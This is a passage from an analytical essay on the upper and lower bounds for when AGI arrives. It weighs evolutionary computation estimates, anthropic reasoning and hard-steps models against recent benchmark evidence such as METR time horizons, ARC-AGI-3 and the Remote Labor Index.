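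The argument from evolutionary algorithms replaces these last two premises with the claim that people will soon have computers fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, all the selection that led to us. People could then breed intelligent programs much as Adrian Thompson bred his circuit.

The argument from problem difficulty depends heavily on its third premise, which is an assumption about what engineers can do. Shulman and Bostrom point out that evidence for this premise has to come from outside the evolutionary argument, and that someone with enough confidence in engineers wouldn't need to mention evolution. Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that are hard for evolution but fairly easy for a modern civilisation. Bacteria, however, build copies of themselves out of simple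 chemicals, which no machine designed by people can do. So evolution's success is some evidence that engineers can succeed, but how much their foresight helps varies a lot between problems.

The hardware premise is easier to check, because it comes down to multiplication.

### The cost of rerunning evolution

Evolving minds in software takes the most computation when testing each candidate, because that means running its brain. Shulman and Bostrom therefore count neurons. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10^5, there would be 10^24 insect neurons. This estimate is high, since most insects have smaller brains. Allowing another factor of ten for all other animals brings the total to 10^25. Before farming, there were fewer than 10^7 humans with about 10^11 neurons each, so they made up less than about a ten-millionth of the total.

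Nervous systems are less than a billion years old. To repeat a billion years of their evolution in one year, a computer would have to run a billion times faster than life, which is like simulating 10^34 neurons in real time. The amount of computation required depends on how detailed the simulation of each neuron must be.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s to repeat a billion years in one |
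|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated as one unit | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 |
| Realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10^40 |
| Realistic behaviour in each part of the cell | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44. Their upper figure matches the multiplication, but the lower one should be 10^34, a thousand times higher. The error doesn't weaken their conclusion, because they already thought 10^31 was out of reach.

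The fastest supercomputer when the paper was written, Japan's K computer, did 10^16 FLOP/s. Computers were then getting ten times more powerful for the same money about every 6.7 years, so a 10^18-fold increase would have taken 120 years. El Capitan, the top-ranked supercomputer in 2025, does about 1.8×10^18 FLOP/s. The largest AI data centres now have the equivalent of about a million H100 chips, or roughly 10^21 FLOP/s in low-precision arithmetic. That is still ten trillion times too slow for the row of the table that needs the least computing power.

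The lowest estimate in the table totals about 3×10^41 FLOP over the year. Ajeya Cotra used a different method for her forecast and got almost the same total. According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, she assumed 10^21 creatures, mostly similar to tiny worms, each performing 10^4 operations a second for 10^16 seconds, for a total of 10^41 operations.

*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues that even this estimate is far too low. Natural selection acts on whole organisms in their surroundings, so a brain's computation has no special status over what happens in the heart or the gut. Counting every relevant atom as one operation per second, the post puts the total at 10^70 operations. Its own inputs (10^28 atoms in a person, 10^10 people, a factor of 10^6 for everything else, and 10^16 seconds) multiply to only 10^60, but that is also out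 of reach.

This way of counting assumes that someone would have to copy evolution atom by atom. But a program that breeds chess players has to play a lot of chess and doesn't have to simulate the wood in the board. Shulman and Bostrom likewise think the best environment for evolving intelligence probably wouldn't imitate nature as closely as possible.

Engineers could reduce the effort in other ways too. Their computers run on electricity, so they wouldn't have to reinvent the chemistry that powers cells, which may have taken much of evolution's effort. A great deal of natural selection also acted on things other than intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. It often selects against intelligence, because a bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and an animal that will probably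 die young has little time to benefit from learning. An engineer could select for intelligence alone, using tests that get gradually harder, and could test a candidate without simulating its whole life.

Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether all this would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. A reduction of 5 would leave the least demanding version at 10^29 FLOP/s, a hundred million times more than the data centre can do, while a reduction of 25 would bring it down to 10^9, which a phone can manage. With that much uncertainty, nobody can use the hardware premise to show that AGI is near, and Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the premise could be made to work.

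These figures also cover only the computation needed to repeat what happened on one planet. If life on an Earth-like planet produces intelligence only once in a million tries, being reasonably sure of success would take about a million times as much computation.

### Why our own existence is weak evidence

We can't infer how often evolution produces intelligence just from the fact that it did so on Earth. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, anyone wondering about the question would have to live on a planet where it did, just as they would if it evolved almost everywhere. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

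Shulman compares intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins have. We could easily have existed on a planet where no animal had sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we probably wouldn't see it, so seeing it is good evidence that it isn't. The existence of our own intelligence isn't the same kind of evidence, because we couldn't have been here to observe a planet where intelligence hadn't evolved.

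Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this. One approach uses the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), under which observers should reason as if they were randomly selected from all the observers in their reference class, the group of beings they count as comparable to themselves. Another adds the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), under which observers should treat their own existence as a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist.

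Imagine two possible universes, each with a million planets with life. In the easy universe, 100,000 of those planets produce a civilisation, while in the hard universe only one does. Suppose all civilisations are the same size and that you consider the two universes equally likely before taking your own existence into account.

| | Easy universe | Hard universe |
|---|---|---|
| Planets with a civilisation | 100,000 | 1 |
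| Probability beforehand | 50% | 50% |
| Probability under SSA | 50% | 50% |
| Probability under SIA | 99.999% | 0.001% |

Under SSA, with evolved observers as the reference class, finding that intelligence evolved doesn't favour either universe, because every observer in both finds the same thing. Under SIA, you multiply each universe's probability by its number of observers, which makes the easy universe 100,000 times as likely as the hard one.

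SSA still lets us learn from other facts. If sonar evolves on every inhabited planet in one possible universe and on 1% of them in another, then seeing sonar multiplies the odds that we are in the first rather than the second by 100, as it would in ordinary reasoning.

### The trouble with both assumptions

Shulman motivates SIA with the example of a radio host who flips a coin and calls one random number from the directory if it lands heads, or 100 if it lands tails. If your phone rings, you should think tails much more likely. SIA treats your existence as the same kind of evidence. But a listener who gets no call can notice that the phone didn't ring, whereas nobody can observe their own nonexistence. People who find that difference important tend to reject SIA.

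SIA also has conclusions that are hard to accept. Shulman and Bostrom note that, with the earlier odds of one in 10^1000, a believer in SIA should happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that we don't live in the hard universe, even if all other evidence made that universe a trillion trillion times more probable. Under SIA, anyone who gives some positive probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must also become certain that we live in one. SIA deserves some suspicion because it can settle a question about biology with almost no biological evidence.

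SIA doesn't favour the easiest possible evolution, though, because the hypotheses also have to fit what we see. If intelligence usually appeared quickly, few civilisations would find that theirs had taken 4.5 billion years. If it were very common, somebody might have colonised Earth before we evolved. Simulated observers weaken the preference for easy evolution further, because if advanced civilisations use most of the available resources to simulate people, more civilisations would add hardly any observers. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that under SIA, intelligence could be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not so rare that most of the universe's resources go unused.

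SSA has a different weakness. Its answers depend on the reference class. In another example from Shulman and Bostrom, God flips a coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. If your reference class includes everyone, the probability of heads is 100/101. If it includes only people who know they are in the first ten rooms, the probability is 1/2. There is no agreed rule for choosing the class. SIA gives 1/2 with either class, which is one of its attractions.

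### Crows, octopuses and elephants

The selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved in our own ancestors. It gives no reason to expect clever animals in other lineages, so the ones that exist are evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve, even under SSA.

The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses went on to evolve large brains, good memories and tool use. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom describe a crow called Betty who, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and can recognise themselves in mirrors. If evolving this level of intelligence from the worm took a one-in-a-billion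 fluke, observers would nearly always find that only their own ancestors had managed it.

That leaves at least two points when the luck could have occurred. One is before the worm. All these animals inherited neurons from it, and they may also have inherited something less obvious. Eyes, for example, evolved separately in many animals, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. The first nervous systems might similarly have had some rare property that made them easy to enlarge into clever brains.

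The other place a hard step could lie is between crows and people. An octopus may be clever in a way that doesn't extend to algebra, much as a chess program's methods don't extend to other subjects. No other living species has human-level intelligence, but this is weaker evidence of a hard step than it seems, because the first species to reach that level may prevent others from following. People are already the dominant tool-users, and all the other hominins are extinct.

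Some biologists doubt that this last stretch was a special event. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) cites a comparative study that found some precursor in other animals for every higher cognitive ability in people. The paper suggests that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among the hominins, and that our species then drove the others to extinction. But many small differences of degree could add up to something very rare, so the precursors don't show that the final stretch was easy.

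### Hard steps and the time that is left

In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), the physicist Brandon Carter updated an argument about timing that he first made in 1983. Intelligence took about the Earth's whole age to evolve, which is within a small factor of how long the planet can support life. Evolution and the ageing of the Sun are different processes, so we wouldn't expect them to take similar amounts of time. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) illustrates how unusual such a match is by comparing the Earth's year with the half-lives of about 3,000 radioactive isotopes. Only 38 of these half-lives, or 1.3%, are between a tenth of a year and ten years.

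Carter's explanation was that intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable. Most planets would then never produce it, and the few that do must produce it while they are still habitable, so it would appear on them with the sort of timing we see on Earth. If intelligence typically took much less time to evolve, we should have appeared early in Earth's history.

Carter calls an evolutionary step hard if it would eventually happen by chance but probably won't happen in the time available. Suppose a planet needs n hard steps in order. The probability of completing them all by time t is roughly proportional to t^n. If the planet stays habitable for a total time T, then among the planets that succeed, the fraction that have done so by time t is

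(t/T)^n

and the average arrival time is T × n/(n + 1). The steps are also evenly spaced on average, and the time left after the last one is about as long as the gap between any two.

If we arrived at the average time, the number of hard steps, n, is the time elapsed divided by the time left. Carter first assumed that the Earth would stay habitable for another five billion years or so, which gives about one hard step. Later work suggested that the brightening Sun would end complex life in about one billion years, and he raised his estimate to between four and eight. Larger numbers fit badly, because with seven hard steps and 1.1 billion years left out of 5.5 billion, only 0.8^7, or 21%, of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as ours did.

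The estimated number of hard steps has since come back down, because recent climate models predict that life on Earth will last longer. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (Graham, Halevy and Abbot, 2024) finds that land plants could survive for up to another 1.86 billion years. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (Zhu, Graham and Abbot, 2025) adds chemical reactions on the sea floor and random changes in volcanic activity, and still finds that more than one billion years is likely. *Maximum lifetime of the vegetative biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) uses a three-dimensional model and gets 1.8 billion years. If 1.86 billion years remain, the best fit is two or three hard steps.

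### What timing can and can't reveal

We can't tell how hard each step was from the number of hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom quote an example from the economist Robin Hanson. People have one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and we hear only from those who succeed. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In one successful attempt, they took 0.3, 5, 15, 17 and 19 minutes. The last three locks look about equally difficult, even though the hardest normally takes a hundred times as long as the easiest of the three. If we replaced the hardest with a lock that takes a million years on average, the successful attempts would look much the same.

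So the timing is good evidence against a history of hundreds of unlikely steps, but not against one or two that were almost impossible. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) built a statistical model of the main evolutionary transitions in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*. They found that the expected time for these to occur probably exceeds the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. Graham and colleagues, quoted in ScienceAlert's *Scientists calculated the ultimate lifespan of Earth's biosphere*, also cautioned that intelligent life could be extremely rare even with few hard steps, since each can be arbitrarily unlikely.

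For AI, it matters more when the hard steps happened, because someone building a machine doesn't have to repeat the origin of life or of cells with nuclei. Suppose there were five hard steps and the last one produced our species. The other four could have happened at any time in the previous 4.5 billion years. The probability that at least one of them happened in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is about 4 × 6 million / 4.5 billion, or 0.5%. For the roughly 65 million years since early primates, it is about 6%. For the 560 million years since the worm, it is about 40%, so for that period the clever octopuses and crows are better evidence than the timing.

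This method can miss a difficult step. *Computation complexity of AGI design* describes a hypothetical mind with an easy part, which ordinary selection can improve, and a hard part, which appears by luck and replaces a crude version of itself. The hard part could have appeared long before its effects became obvious. Shulman and Bostrom also describe dead ends. Suppose that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but that the first kind to evolve takes over and usually can't be scaled up to human intelligence. Most planets would then never reach that level, and the lucky ones would show no unusual delay. Engineers could also reach a dead end, though they are better than evolution at abandoning a design and starting again.

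### Whether there were any hard steps

Mills and colleagues (Science Advances, 2025) question the reasoning that led to the idea of hard steps. Carter had dismissed the idea that intelligence evolves quickly because he found it "hard to think of any particular reason" for such a long delay. Mills and colleagues reply that geology provides one, because the air had too little oxygen for most of Earth's history. People can't live permanently with less than about 53% to 59% of today's oxygen, and the atmosphere has reliably held that much only for about the last 400 million years, or the last 9% of Earth's history. Open fires, and therefore most industry, need about 88%.

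The coincidence mostly disappears if we count from when the air became breathable. On that count, humans appeared 400 million years into a window of roughly 1.4 to 2.3 billion years, or 17% to 29% of the way through. That timing doesn't require a hard step, but it doesn't rule one out either, since with a single hard step, 17% to 29% of successful planets would be at least as early.

The other evidence for hard steps is that certain events, such as the origin of animals or of cells with nuclei, seem to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues offer two other explanations. Sometimes an innovation happens repeatedly and all but one of the resulting groups die out. For example, the event that led to more than 500,000 species of land plants was a complex cell turning a captured bacterium into a permanent organ for photosynthesis. An amoeba called *Paulinella* did something very similar about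 100 million years ago, though biologists long thought this had happened only once. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived a billion years ago and died out, we would almost certainly never have found out. In other cases, the first group to succeed may take all the food and space, or change the environment so much that no other group can repeat the innovation. Oxygen from photosynthesis, for example, destroyed the conditions in which life began.

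Carter had already answered the point about oxygen in his 2007 paper. Living things made the oxygen, so the long wait for it may have been a wait for a hard step. Mills and colleagues think that once photosynthesis existed, the rise of oxygen may have been only a matter of time, but they agree that if that rise was unlikely, a version of the hard-steps model survives. They don't claim to have refuted the model, and they propose to test it by looking for oxygen in the atmospheres of other Earth-like planets, where it should be common if they are right.

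In his reply, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson accepts that any particular step might have waited for the right conditions. But he says this doesn't explain why the big changes are roughly evenly spaced, or why the gaps are about as long as the time the Earth has left. He also thinks the universe looks so empty that civilisations that spread through space must be extremely rare, perhaps one per million galaxies. He argues that if slow, improbable steps don't explain this rarity, there must be some huge barrier that planets get only one chance to pass, and he faults Mills and colleagues for not discussing what it could be.

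The even spacing is weaker evidence than Hanson suggests. In the list that Mills and colleagues examine, the gaps average 0.84 billion years and typically vary by 0.2 to 0.4 billion. Five random hard steps would give gaps that are equal on average but vary by about 0.7 billion, so the actual gaps are more regular than the model predicts. People also chose which events to put on the list. And the gaps are much further from the time remaining if the Earth has 1.8 billion years left instead of 1 billion. The emptiness of space is a better argument, but the barrier could come after intelligence, and then the emptiness wouldn't be evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve.

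The result of this dispute matters less for building AI than for finding aliens, because a hard step in evolution may have supplied something a computer program doesn't need, such as oxygen. If all the hard steps were like that, evolution could have needed incredible luck to produce worms but very little to get from worms to us.

### How firm the upper bound is

Under SIA, the evolution of intelligence on a planet like ours probably didn't require extreme luck. Rerunning evolution would take the 10^34 to 10^44 FLOP/s in the table, multiplied by a factor to account for the planets where intelligence doesn't evolve. This gives an upper bound, but it is far too high to help with forecasting and only as reliable as SIA.

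Under SSA, we can't put a number on the bound. The intelligence of crows and octopuses makes it unlikely that getting from early nervous systems to clever animals was very hard, and the timing makes it unlikely that several hard steps came near the end. But one step of unknown difficulty could remain, either in the evolution of the first neurons or in the last few million years. Shulman and Bostrom describe the support from SSA as mixed and perhaps moderate, which seems fair.

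The more luck evolution needed, the less its success shows that people can build general intelligence without a theory of it. Luck of one in 10^1000 is equivalent to guessing about 3,300 binary digits correctly, which is less than half a kilobyte. An engineer could perhaps work those digits out by understanding what they were for, but would never find them by guessing with no sign of which guesses were close.

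Builders have an advantage over evolution because they can study existing brains, copy parts of them, and train machines on what people have written. Estimates of how much computation a brain performs also don't depend on how likely brains were to evolve.

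## What present AI systems say about the lower bound

Brains and evolution are evidence about the upper bound. The evidence for the lower bound is AI's failures so far, but each failure rules out only the approach its builders tried, at the scale they tried it. Another approach might need less effort, and the same approach might work with ten times the computing power.

### What a failed attempt rules out

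In 1955 John McCarthy and three colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund ten people to spend two months at Dartmouth College the following summer, working out how machines could use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems. The summer produced no machine with general intelligence, which shows only that building one with the computers of 1956 takes more than about twenty person-months.

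Expert systems were a much more serious attempt. In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers interviewed specialists and wrote down what they knew as if-then rules. Stanford's MYCIN used several hundred rules to choose antibiotics, and in a blind evaluation from 1979, specialists rated its treatment plans at least as highly as those of Stanford's own faculty. But McCarthy pointed out in 1984 that MYCIN would prescribe two weeks of tetracycline to a patient with cholera, who would die long before the course ended. Its rules covered bacteria and drugs but not the fact that patients can die. The Cyc project, which began the same year, tried to supply this sort of common sense by hand. Its staff wrote millions of statements over several decades and did not reach AGI. That is good evidence against hand-written rules, but not against other methods.

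Neural networks show that a method can fail at a small scale and work at a larger one. Researchers had backpropagation in the 1980s, and by 1989 a network trained with it could read handwritten digits. In 1995 such networks still couldn't recognise everyday objects in photographs. In 2012 a much larger network, trained by the same basic method on far more pictures, won the main competition in object recognition by a wide margin.

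When a current model fails at something people can do, AGI requires more than that model, trained and tested in that way. It could require much more or hardly anything more.

### Long software tasks

METR proposed its time horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then ran AI models on the same tasks and fitted a curve relating each model's success rate to the time people needed. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve gives a 50% success rate. This length reflects the difficulty of the tasks, measured by how long they take people, and the model may finish them much faster.

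In March 2025, the best public model had a horizon of about an hour. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do nearly every task in METR's set. METR then added harder tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

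The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be 12 hours or 62. Equal multiples of time are also not equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

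Models do worse when success is hard to define. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Everyday work also seems to be harder for present AI systems than METR's benchmark tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compared horizons based on those tasks with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He calculated that at an 80% success rate the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. He had to infer the benchmark horizons from a different index of capability, so the ratios are rough, but only an enormous error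 could account for the whole gap. Some gap is to be expected, because tasks at work often don't come with clear instructions and everything needed to do them, as benchmark tasks do.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation designs tests of how well a system learns something new. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its paper on the latest test, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The test consists of small video games on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to try actions to learn what they do, guess the goal and plan how to reach it.

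For each level, the score is

S = (h/a)²

where a is the number of actions the AI takes and h is the number taken by a fairly efficient person who is also new to the game. Twice as many actions as the person earns 25%, and ten times as many earns 1%. Levels that the AI doesn't finish score zero, and later levels count for more. There is an upper limit on the credit for beating the human figure.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. By July the best verified score was 7.78%, achieved by GPT-5.6 Sol, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the setup, and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*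 that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% and 100% on the same two setups in November, and that Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score on the standard setup, 81.2%.

The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. In the other, an adapter from the model's provider also preserves its private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets long. OpenAI had noticed in July that Sol, which had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, did badly at simple puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. Sol finished all six levels when its reasoning was retained and its history condensed.

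Low scores can therefore be misleading evidence for a lower bound. Much of Sol's failure in July came from the testing software, so the 7.78% was not a limit even of that model. However, the ARC Prize Foundation reasonably worries that people can build their own solutions into the software around a model. In one game, a set of hand-designed tools raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but in another game the same tools left it at 0%. An adapter that only lets a model remember its own reasoning doesn't seem to give that kind of help, since the people in the comparison could remember theirs. The higher scores are therefore the better guide to what these models can do, though the standard scores are better for comparing them.

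An ordinary person who took the whole test would probably score below 100%. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game if at least two of them finished it, so people can solve all the games only in the sense that somebody solved each one.

### Freelance projects and open problems in mathematics

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already been paid to complete, in fields such as product design, architecture, animation and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. The agents received the same briefs and files, and reviewers judged whether a reasonable client would find each result at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

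In November 2026 Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2's score is a sixteenfold rise in about a year, but it still fails nearly six projects in ten. If a 27-hour horizon applied to all kinds of work, a model with one would pass well over half of these projects. The horizon evidently applies to software tasks with checkable answers, but someone has to look at an architect's drawing or an animation to check it.

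In 2026, AI systems did important original work in mathematics, which removed a lower bound that many people had thought was safe. Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. The conjecture is that in any network where every link is part of some loop, one can choose a set of loops that together use each link exactly twice. Faisal attributes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, to the mathematician Levent Alpöge working with Claude. Faisal also mentions OpenAI's proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid moves when an outside force acts on it.

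Mathematicians chose most of these targets long before anyone could have trained a model on them, so the targets are better evidence than a benchmark that companies can practise for. But they cover a narrow range of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all of which lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and training can reward correct ones. It cautioned that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up.

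### How a ceiling and a floor come apart

The same models make mistakes that a child wouldn't. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, arranged in groups of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

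The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Given several tries, they got at least one right answer in every group. But when a group counted only if the model was consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants, they averaged 85.8%, and the best scored 92.4%. The weakest of the 18 models scored 80 percentage points lower on the strict measure than on the lenient one. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

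Kelly and colleagues call the lenient score a ceiling and the strict score a floor. The two can be far apart because they measure different things. Suppose a model finds a proof of some lemma in 1% of its attempts. If its users have a program that checks proofs, they can run the model 500 times and have a 99.3% chance of getting a correct proof, and the 495 or so failures waste only computing time. Now suppose another model is right 97% of the time at a clerical job that nobody checks. If its errors are independent, it has a 54% chance of getting through 20 items without a mistake. The first model may be more useful than the second, even though it is far less reliable.

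Time horizons vary similarly with the reliability required. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 27 hours, and its odds of success fall by 45% each time the task length doubles, which is roughly the typical rate. Its horizon is then about 5.4 hours at 80% reliability and about 8 minutes at 99%. An employer can go by the 27-hour horizon if the work is easy to check, but otherwise needs the 8-minute one.

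Current models are unusual in combining such strong abilities with failures on such easy questions, though people's abilities are also uneven and they make simple mistakes when tired. The clearest examples are in vision. *HumanSightBench* (2026) contains 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, and current models were consistently weak on them. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) requires looking back and forth over a picture, for example to count its separate regions. Three people averaged 96.1% on it, while the best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. Claude Fable 5, which was already very strong at programming, scored 3.5%. These results date from July, and newer models may do better.

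### Whether a score measures the distance left

A score of 41% on the Remote Labor Index doesn't mean that AI is 41% of the way to doing freelance work. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) explains that AI capability has no scale with equal steps like the degrees on a thermometer. A higher score is decent evidence that one model is better than another, but it doesn't show how much better.

Under the ARC-AGI-3 scoring formula, an agent that finished only the first of five levels in every game, as efficiently as a person, would score 6.7%. An agent that finished every level but took three times as many actions as a person would score 11%, and one that took only 26% more actions would score 63%. Going from the first agent to the second, which means finishing every game instead of none, adds about 4 points. Going from the second to the third adds 52 points, though it may take only a modest improvement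 in planning.

Test designers also choose questions that machines get wrong. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the ARC Prize Foundation's goal as tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI". *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) recounts how the foundation built each version around weaknesses that remained after the previous one. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it guarantees that some model will score low at first, however much or little human work the faults affect. The foundation acknowledges this and calls the gap it measures a moving target. It plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

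High scores can mislead too. When the foundation checked Gemini 3 on an earlier ARC test, the model used the test's number code for colours, in which 3 stands for green, although the prompt hadn't mentioned the code. The model had probably been trained on a lot of ARC material, so its score partly reflected practice.

Finding new failures is also getting expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two specialists on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require at least 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. If nobody pays for such tests, the number of known failures will shrink even if the number of actual failures does not.

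In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers do as well as adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. His explanation was that animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution has had time to make them extremely good at it, and we don't notice how much work it takes. Abstract reasoning is recent, so we are still bad at it, which is why it seems hard to us.

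This pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, closely fits the mistakes in *Humanity's First Exam*. If it holds, the jobs that feel difficult are a poor guide to what AGI still lacks. But it describes a tendency, and people remember the cases that fit. They rarely mention tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as recognising a ringing telephone, or hard for both, such as predicting earthquakes. Transcribing speech is also an old perceptual skill by Moravec's standard, yet computers learned to do it well years before they could do research mathematics.

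It took longer to get self-driving cars to handle rare situations than common ones. This is a reason for caution when people infer from the tasks machines have mastered that few new ideas are missing. In 2012 Google announced that its self-driving cars had covered 300,000 miles under computer control without an accident, which must have included most of the situations a driver meets. Its sister company Waymo didn't open a driverless taxi service to the general public until 2020, and then only in part of Phoenix.

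Models could do almost none of ARC-AGI-3 in March and nearly all of it by September, and no one has identified a new theory that explains the improvement. Even systems much smaller than the leading ones have done well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that used an open model and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard in nine hours on a single graphics card. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary design choices, none of them decisive. The share of tasks still unsolved therefore doesn't show how many ideas are missing. The remaining tasks might require no new ideas, one idea for all of them, or a separate idea for each.

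### Whether AGI has already arrived

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Nature, February 2026), Chen, Belkin and two colleagues argue that there is no longer a lower bound because AGI already exists. They assume that people have general intelligence and ask what standard people meet. No person can do everything, and a surgeon who can't read music or speak Japanese still has general intelligence, so it would be unfair to demand more of a machine. They conclude that current systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

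*Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), a page of extracts from the comment, includes a complaint about sceptics, that hypotheses which "retreat before each new success" are dogma. That is fair criticism of anyone who said machines would never do original mathematics and now says it was never a sign of intelligence. It doesn't apply to a standard that someone fixed in advance and that machines still miss. The Remote Labor Index, for example, has had the same pass mark since October 2025, and machines still fall below it on most projects.

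One objection to the comment is that it compares people and language models only by their outputs. Similar outputs needn't mean similar intelligence, the objector says, because people built the models and know that they work by predicting text. If AGI means a machine that can do certain work, this objection fails, because how the machine does the work is irrelevant to whether it can. The objection is stronger as a warning against predicting a model's other abilities from its test results. A person who passes a medical exam can usually do many related things that the exam didn't cover, but we can't assume the same of a system that learned in a different way.

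A commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) thought the familiar objections were no longer very convincing and would instead consider emotional understanding, the lack of individual lived experience, and what a body contributes to learning. These would matter for AGI to the extent that some cognitive work depends on them, as nursing and teaching small children probably do. None of the tests described above covers either job.

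Most of the disagreement is about which definition to use, and the lower bound changes with it.

| Definition | Do systems of late 2026 meet it? | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| As broadly capable as an individual person, allowing for gaps (Chen and colleagues) | Arguably yes | None left |
| Roughly the full range of human cognitive work (AGI as defined at the start) | No: the best agent fails 59% of freelance projects | More than these systems |
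| Able to learn any skill as efficiently as a person (ARC Prize) | Not shown: they match people on ARC-AGI-3, but train on thousands of times more text than a person meets | Probably more than these systems |
| Every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people (HLMI) | No | More than these systems, plus capable robots |

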